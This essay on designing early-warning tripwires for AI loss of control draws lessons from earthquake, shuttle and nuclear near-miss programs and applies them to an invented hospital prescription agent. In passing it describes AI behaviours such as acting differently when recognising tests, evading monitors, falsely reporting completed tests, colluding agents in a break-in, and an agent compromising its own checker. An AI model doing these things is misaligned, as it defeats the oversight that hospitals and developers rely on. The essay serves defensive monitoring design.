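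| Israel, 1973 and 2023 | A model may behave differently when it recognises a test | Developers control much of what it sees and can partly read its internal activity |
| *Columbia* | Harmless incidents can make people too confident | Later models may be able to do more damage |
| Pinatubo | People can reason about causes without a matching precedent | No past AI catastrophe shows how large the harm could be |

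AI precedents also go out of date much faster than earthquake precedents. The earthquakes of 1966 and 2004 broke the same fault, but AI models can change within months. METR tested Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, and by December the UK AI Security Institute was reporting on Mythos 5.2. A list of ten AI incidents may describe several different systems, some no longer in use. Successive models often share training methods, so some behaviors probably carry over, but developers have to test to find out which.

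They can run those tests on a scale impossible for earthquakes or eruptions. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in July 2026. At one earthquake every 22 years, Parkfield would take 220,000 years to produce 10,000.

AI researchers can also change one condition and keep the rest the same, as Vaid did with the number of accepted cheats that agents could see, whereas volcanologists cannot make Ontake erupt again with a different history. Controlled experiments on AI could show, before anyone relies on an indicator in an emergency, that it depends on a narrow set of conditions.

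Evaluation awareness limits what these experiments can establish. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 did in peralice's small experiment, thousands of runs without misbehaviour may mainly show how it behaves in tests.

The mistake NASA made with *Columbia* may be especially tempting for AI companies, because they have had many incidents and no catastrophe. The amount of foam that shuttles shed stayed roughly constant over the years, whereas AI models are becoming more capable. So if an incident ended harmlessly only because the model couldn't do more damage, it is weak evidence about how a similar incident would end with a stronger model.

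## How to design AI tripwires that depend less on precedent

NASA's managers looked at how earlier foam strikes had ended. They would have learned more by asking what it would take for foam to destroy a shuttle, and how likely the next large piece was to do it. People who design AI tripwires can likewise start from the harm they want to prevent. AI companies do some of this when they set capability thresholds, but those thresholds cover a model in general. A tripwire for one use of a model can be much more specific.

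Suppose that a group of hospitals uses an AI agent to maintain its prescription software. Doctors enter their orders, the software stores them, and nurses read the doses from screens on the wards. About 20,000 prescriptions are active at any time. The agent fixes faults, tests each update on a copy of the system, and installs it overnight. It has never caused a serious incident, so the hospitals have no precedent to copy. (The hospitals and all their figures are invented.)

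### Start from the harm and work backwards

The designers first name the harm, which is that a patient gets the wrong dose because a ward screen shows the wrong one. Defining the harm as "the agent corrupts the stored prescriptions" would have left out cases where a faulty display shows wrong doses while the stored orders stay correct.

Next, the designers work out how the harm could happen. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) divides the route to a harm into a hazard, an event and a consequence. Here the hazard is an agent that can alter the software, the event is a wrong dose on a screen, and the consequence is an injured patient. The wrong dose appears before anyone is hurt, so it is a good place for a tripwire. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that traces routes forwards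 from what the AI system can do and backwards from the harm. Working backwards helps the designers find what every route has in common.

| What any route needs | What that means in the hospitals | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The stored order or the display has to change | Every change to either, whoever makes it |
| Resources | The change needs a login with permission to make it | New logins and wider permissions |
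| Time | The wrong dose has to stay on the screen until a nurse gives it | How long changes go unchecked |
| Lack of oversight | The pharmacist and the nurse both have to miss it | Skipped checks and disabled monitoring |

These indicators work whether the cause is an agent with bad aims, an honest mistake or a hacker. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, recommend a similar focus on where people deploy an AI system, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. They argue that researchers still know too little about how a model's abilities and tendencies lead to loss of control. They define a "state of vulnerability" as one in which AI systems have enough access and ability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it, such as misalignment or a malfunction. The hospitals could be in a small version of that state for years without an incident, and they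 could find out by reading a list of the agent's permissions.

The list is reliable only to the extent that every route needs the things on it. An agent without permission to change an order might persuade a technician or ask another agent to do it, so the designers watch changes by anyone, not just those made with the agent's own login. They may also be able to remove something a route needs instead of watching it. If the agent can do its work without permission to edit live prescriptions, the hospitals should take that permission away.

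### Watch effects as well as suspected causes

The agent's written reasoning and failed login attempts are signs of a possible cause. Like Indonesia's earthquake detectors, they cover only some causes, so the designers add two checks on the effect. Every hour, a program compares the stored orders with a separate copy that the agent cannot change. Every week, pharmacists choose 300 prescriptions at random and compare the ward screens with what the doctors ordered.

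Like tide gauges, these checks do not depend on the cause of a problem, but they may leave little time to respond. The hourly program is fast but would miss a faulty display. The pharmacists would notice one, though perhaps not until days after the fault began.

### Set thresholds by how rare a reading is

Without past incidents, the designers cannot set a threshold at the level that came before one. They can do what the Parkfield designers did for four of their networks and use the rarity of a reading. Suppose they count how many stored prescriptions change each week outside the doctors' normal work. If ordinary weeks are independent and alike, each of the *N* weeks on record and the week to come is equally likely to have the highest count. So

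P(next week is higher than all *N* earlier weeks) = 1 / (*N* + 1)

A threshold set at the highest reading from 99 ordinary weeks gives a false alarm in 1% of weeks. But 99 weeks is nearly two years, and the hospitals will probably replace the model before then. Running ten copies of the agent on test data for ten weeks would give 100 readings, though these would be useful only if the test work resembled the real work. The designers would have to start again after each major change to the model. They would also have to check that the ordinary weeks were ordinary, because if the agent had misused its access from the start, the threshold would be too high.

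A rare reading is not always dangerous. A new drug supplier might lead staff to update a thousand prescriptions in one night, while three wrong doses of a strong drug might not noticeably change the count. Designers can use rarity to predict how many false alarms they will get, but they can estimate how many dangers they will miss only by staging failures and checking whether the indicators detect them.

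### Say in advance what silence would show

Before they switch an indicator on, the designers write down what they will and will not conclude if it does not trigger. The weekly check by pharmacists shows why this is useful. If 1% of prescriptions were wrong, the chance that 300 random ones would all be correct is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding no errors is good evidence that fewer than 1% are wrong. But 1% of 20,000 prescriptions is 200, and if only ten were wrong, the pharmacists would have about a 14% chance of finding any of them.

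So the designers might write that a clean check makes widespread errors unlikely, is weak evidence about errors in a few prescriptions, and is no evidence of how the agent will behave after its next update. They should find this easier to write honestly if they do it before a year without alarms has passed.

They also need to know that the alarm still works when it is silent. Each week, a staff member can change a fictional patient's dose and check whether the hourly program detects the change. If it does not, the lack of alerts since the last successful test is very weak evidence that there was nothing to detect.

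Companies may resist making such precise statements. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes defining AI incidents by reference to the claims a company makes in its "national security case", an argument that its system is safe enough. It acknowledges that this gives companies a reason to make as few claims as possible, so that they have fewer incidents to report. Companies could also say as little as possible in their statements about silence, so a regulator or outside reviewer should decide which questions those statements have to answer.

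### How the US nuclear regulator scores near misses

American nuclear engineers also had very few serious accidents to learn from. In 1978, a review group recommended that the regulator analyse possible precursors as they appeared. According to the National Academy of Engineering, the regulator set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program the following summer, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. The program's analysts estimate the chance that an event could have led to core damage, meaning serious damage to the reactor's fuel, rather than how closely the event resembles Three Mile Island.

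The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1999) describes the calculation as "mapping failures observed during the event onto accident sequences in risk models". Each plant has a model of the combinations of failures that would end in core damage. The analysts mark the equipment that broke as failed in the model, then estimate how likely it is that enough of the remaining equipment would also have failed to cause core damage. They also consider whether the crew could have repaired something or found another way to cool the reactor.

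The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out two kinds of score:

- If something happened that could start an accident, such as a loss of outside power, the score is the chance that core damage would have followed.
- If equipment was out of order but nothing happened, the score is the increase in the chance of core damage while it was out of order.

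If both apply, the analysts use the higher score. An event generally counts as a precursor at a score of one in a million, though the threshold for the first kind of event can be higher at some plants. At one in 1,000, it is a "significant precursor", which the commission reports to Congress.

An event can get a high score even when it ends well. In 1994, while the reactor at Wolf Creek in Kansas was shut down, operators combined two operations, which was not allowed. About 9,200 gallons of cooling water drained into a storage tank. The operators recognised the problem immediately and closed a valve, and the cooling system warmed by only 7°F. The analysts scored the event at three in 1,000. In 2002, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio got six in 1,000 for a damaged reactor lid and other faults that could have weakened emergency cooling, although no accident had begun.

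The analysts also look for faults that overlap. If one of a plant's two backup generators fails its monthly test, it may have been useless since the previous test. If the other was out for maintenance during five of those days, the plant may have had no working backup generator on those days. Separate reports on each generator could make both faults look minor.

Most events turn out to matter little, so the number of incidents alone would be a poor guide to the danger. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes how analysts started with 165 event reports, set aside 141 after a first check, and ended up with ten precursors, one of which came from an inspection and had no event report. Over ten years they found 74 precursors, two of which accounted for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two contributed about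 67 times as much risk as each of the others.

This method depends less on past accidents, but it still depends on what the analysts' models include. The commission finished adding earthquakes to all of its plant models only in December 2017, and high winds in 2020. Most of the models still leave out fires or floods that start inside the plant, so analysts have to estimate those risks separately. Analysts can also select any event that a reviewer thinks could have led to core damage, even if it fits none of the listed criteria.

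### Scoring a near miss by the hospitals' agent

Suppose the agent tests an update that changes a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg. It should run the test on the copy, but someone has entered the wrong address, so the update changes a real patient's prescription. The hourly program detects the change, and staff correct it before the patient's next dose.

If the hospitals look only at the outcome, they may record this as proof that their safeguards work. To score it as the nuclear analysts would, they take the wrong dose as given and ask how likely it was to reach the patient. Suppose that the hourly program misses 10% of such errors, the pharmacist's morning review misses 20%, and the nurse misses 30%. If these checks fail independently, the chance is

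0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006, or 0.6%

The program worked that night, but the designers still use its usual 10% chance of failure because they want to know how close the event came to causing harm.

The assumption that the checks fail independently is doubtful. A nurse may trust a dose because a pharmacist has already approved it. If the agent maintains the program that checks its work, one bad update could damage both. The table shows what happens if the nurse misses 80% of the errors that the pharmacist missed, and if the program has a 50% chance of failing.

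| Assumption | Chance that the wrong dose reaches the patient |
|---|---|
| The checks fail independently | 0.6% |
| The nurse relies on the pharmacist | 1.6% |
| An update can damage the hourly program | 3% |
| Both | 8% |

The answer varies more than tenfold without any change in what happened that night. It would also be higher if the test had changed more prescriptions. The calculation is still useful because it shows that the hospitals should stop the agent from maintaining the program that checks it.

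The hospitals can also score a period without incidents. Suppose staff switch the hourly program off for two weeks, and a bad update reaches the live system about once a year. The chance of a bad update in those two weeks is about 3.8%. Using the independent figures, switching the program off raises the chance that such an update harms a patient from 0.6% to 6%. The two weeks therefore added about 0.038 × (0.06 − 0.006), or 0.2 percentage points, to the risk of harm, even if every dose was correct.

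Scores for AI are much less reliable than scores for reactors. Engineers have long records of how often pumps and generators fail, but the hospitals would be guessing how often their checks fail. Jackson and colleagues point out that the classical method assumes analysts can broadly identify in advance how a system can fail. AI systems used in open-ended settings fit this assumption poorly, and language models can make errors that are hard to see in their output. A route to failure left out of the calculation adds nothing to the score, however likely it is. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as still "nascent".

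A range such as "between 0.5% and 10%" therefore reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure, and it is often enough to decide which near misses to investigate first. The hospitals should recalculate the range when they change the model, because a more capable agent may get past checks that stopped the old one.

### Test the indicators on a failure type left out of the design

To learn how well their indicators detect unfamiliar dangers, the designers can make some known dangers unfamiliar. They list ten types of failure, such as deleted orders, swapped patients, borrowed logins and false reports of completed tests. Then they proceed as follows:

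1. Someone outside the design team removes one type from the list and all examples of it from the data.
2. The designers choose indicators and set thresholds using the other nine types.
3. Testers stage the missing type many times on a copy of the system, and the designers may not adjust anything.
4. The team records whether the indicators detected it reliably enough, for example in at least 19 of 20 attempts.
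5. They repeat the whole process for each of the other types.

This is a harder test than holding back random examples or, as with Flu Trends, another ordinary winter.

Even a perfect result leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the indicators would miss a share *m* of all failure types, the chance of catching *n* types in a row is (1 − *m*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *m* at which this chance falls to 5%:

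*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Types withheld in turn, all caught | 95% upper bound on the share of types missed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

So the hospitals could catch all ten types and still miss about a quarter of the types they might meet. If they caught nine of the ten, the bound would rise to 39%. Staging the same types a thousand times would not lower it, because that measures how well they detect those types, not how many others they would miss.

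The bound also assumes that the ten types are a fair sample of what could go wrong. They are probably easier to detect than average, since somebody has already noticed them. Some may be so similar that removing one leaves most of its signs in the data, so the designers should remove similar types together. An agent that recognises a staged failure as a test may also behave differently. The true miss rate could therefore be higher than the bound.

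Each type gives a fair test of a given set of indicators only once. If the designers change an indicator to catch a type it missed, they have used that type in the design, and they need a new one to test whether the change helped with anything else.

### Count the false alarms and grade the responses

Every new indicator adds false alarms. Suppose that the hospitals have ten independent indicators and that each gives a false alarm in 1% of weeks. The chance of at least one in a given week is

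1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

That comes to about five weeks a year with a false alarm. If the hospitals stopped the agent for a week each time, they would be without it for more than a month a year, and staff would soon want to ignore the alarms. A long list can be much worse, as it was in the Soviet RYAN programme, which had 292 indicators.

The designers could raise the thresholds. To have only one such week a year, they would have to limit each indicator to false alarms in about 0.2% of weeks. But by the rule for rare readings, they would need data from about 500 ordinary weeks to set thresholds that high. Higher thresholds would also miss more dangers.

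Another option is to act only when two indicators signal in the same week. If the indicators are independent, false alarms would then cause a response about once in four and a half years. They would do so more often if one unusual update could set off several indicators. This rule would also repeat the mistake at Mount Ontake, where officials let missing signs outweigh the one that was present.

A better solution is to match the cost of the response to the strength of the signal. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* gives four colours that the commission uses for inspection findings. They run from green, for an event that adds less than one in a million to the chance of core damage, to red, for one in 10,000 or more. For AI, Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes three severity classes so that people can respond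 in proportion when a system begins to operate outside human control. The hospitals could use a simpler scheme:

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| One indicator of a possible cause | Someone reads the agent's records within a day, and a person must approve its updates until then |
| Two such indicators in a week, or a near miss scored above 1% | The agent works only on the copy until staff find the reason |
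| A confirmed wrong dose on a ward screen | Staff suspend the agent, cancel its logins and give doses from the doctors' original orders |

With this scheme, most false alarms only slow updates for a day, so the hospitals can keep the thresholds low. They should also decide in advance who can restore the agent's permissions and on what evidence, since a week without alarms may only mean that the suspended agent has had no chance to act.

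### What hazard analysis can add

A list of routes to harm can easily leave one out. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that engineers use in aviation, cars and railways, helps designers look for gaps systematically. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four stages. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. Second, they draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. Third, they ask how each control action could become unsafe. Finally, they work out what could cause that.

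An action can be unsafe because it does not happen, because it happens and causes harm, because it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or because it lasts too long or not long enough. Take the pharmacist's power to suspend the agent:

- The pharmacist does not suspend the agent when it puts wrong doses on the screens.
- The pharmacist suspends it halfway through an update, so the stored orders and the screens no longer match.
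- The pharmacist suspends it after nurses have given the morning doses.
- The pharmacist lets it resume before anyone has corrected the fault.

Designers who relied on a record of AI misbehaviour would be unlikely to think of the half-finished update, because the agent did nothing wrong and the tripwire's response caused the danger. They can now change that response so that suspending the agent returns the software to its previous version.

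The method does not have to take very long. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects, and by the study's estimate, doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but the estimate was made after the incidents and concerned the reliability of Google's services, not AI. Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss. He showed this on one AI scenario and did not measure how many causes a good expert workshop would have found.

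STPA also depends on the diagram. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) explains that STPA is appealing for AI because a system can become dangerous even when every component works as intended. But the paper applies STPA to a simple arrangement with one controller, and leaves systems with several AI agents, or with AI that modifies itself, for later work. An analyst who diagrammed OpenAI's July 2026 tests as thousands of separate agents would have had no connections between agents to examine. To find the message board, the analyst would have had to ask whether the agents could communicate through something they shared.

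### Scores for loss of control

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining many indicators into a single measure of danger. Each model gets a score for misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion, and the three scores are multiplied. They cover 13 aspects of behaviour, such as self-preservation, skill at cyberattacks and deception, and come from 29 evaluation tasks. This approach resembles the list of what any route must involve, since a model that lacks one of the three should be less dangerous.

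Huang and colleagues tested 13 models in 400 simulated cases. They counted a case as a failure if the model carried out a harmful task and a monitor did not notice. The correlation between the score and the failure rate was 0.84 across models, and 0.57 when they also compared individual scenarios. Because they tested only 13 models, the true correlation across models could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95.

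The result suggests that short tests can help predict which models will do badly in longer ones. Short tests are also cheaper, and developers can use them to find what to fix. Training one model on the aspects where it did worst cut its failure rate from 32% to 25%.

The test is much weaker evidence about unfamiliar dangers. Huang and colleagues designed the scenarios around known precursors, combining one aspect from each of the score's three factors. A danger that involved none of the 13 aspects would have appeared in neither the score nor the test. Because the factors are multiplied, a model with no misaligned motive would also score zero, yet Stix and colleagues warn that a plain malfunction could cause a loss of control too. The hospitals' wrong address is a small example. Leaving whole aspects out of the score, then testing it on scenarios that depend on them, would show more about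 how it handles something new.

### Why rising variance is not enough

Ecologists and climate scientists sometimes look for signs that do not depend on the details of a system. One is rising variance, meaning that a measurement swings more widely around its average. Some systems recover from small disturbances more and more slowly as they approach a tipping point. In a simple model, a share *a* of each disturbance remains at the next step, while random shocks with variance *σ*² keep arriving. The variance of the measurement is then

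*σ*² / (1 − *a*²)

If *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples, even though the shocks are no larger. The hospitals could watch for this in the number of unresolved software faults. Wider swings might mean that the agent and the staff are losing their ability to keep up.

This indicator can be used without a past disaster to learn from, but it works only if the system weakens gradually before it fails. The wrong address caused a sudden change in a system that was working normally, so there was no slowing recovery to detect. A model that waits for an opportunity might not show this sign either. Steady variance is therefore little evidence that a sudden failure won't happen. Variance can also rise for harmless reasons, such as when the hospitals install more updates, so a rise is only a reason to look more closely.

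### Before and after a warning shot

A tripwire allows people to act before any incident. If the hospitals have agreed to remove the agent's access when someone disables the hourly program, they should do so that day, even if every dose has been correct, rather than wait for a warning shot.

Some proposed warning scales make that kind of waiting more likely. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies the method of military indicator lists to AI. It proposes seven indicators, including deception and attempts to acquire resources without permission, and warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 1 means that researchers have seen the signs only in experiments, level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and level 4 includes widespread incidents and measurable harm. This is a clear way to tell officials what has happened so far, but the level rises only as people observe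 more. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually, but if it came suddenly, the level could still be low the day before. Governments should therefore also act on what AI systems have the access and ability to do.

When an incident does occur, people have to work out what it means. In Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA usefully proposes that a council of officials and experts ask which plausible explanation of the signals is most dangerous, and what they should do now if it is true. RYAN shows the risk of asking only this, because officers who look for alarming explanations will find them. The council would guard against this by also listing the evidence against each explanation and the gaps in what it knows.

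The designers should then widen their list instead of copying the incident into it. After the near miss with the 50 mg dose, the obvious new indicator is a test update with the wrong address. The hospitals should add it, since the same mistake could happen again. But they should also change one detail of the incident at a time and ask whether they would still have noticed:

| What if... | Would the hospitals have noticed? | What to add |
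|---|---|---|
| the update had changed the display instead of the stored order? | Perhaps not for days | An automatic check of the ward screens |
| a technician had made the change? | Yes, the hourly program would probably have detected it | Nothing |
| the update had also changed the separate copy? | Probably not before the morning review | A second copy that nobody can edit |
| the dose had changed slowly over a month? | Perhaps not | A comparison with the original order, not just with last week's |

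Designers of indicators can ask similar questions about the Hugging Face break-in. What if the agents had shared information through their code instead of a message board, or had written nothing about the attack in their reasoning? If one of these versions would have triggered no indicator, the designers have found a gap before an incident exposes it.

Each added indicator uses up part of the false-alarm budget. If the hospitals can handle only ten indicators, they can use the tests with withheld types to decide which one to drop. An indicator that has detected only failures like the one it was built for is a better candidate to drop than one that has not fired.
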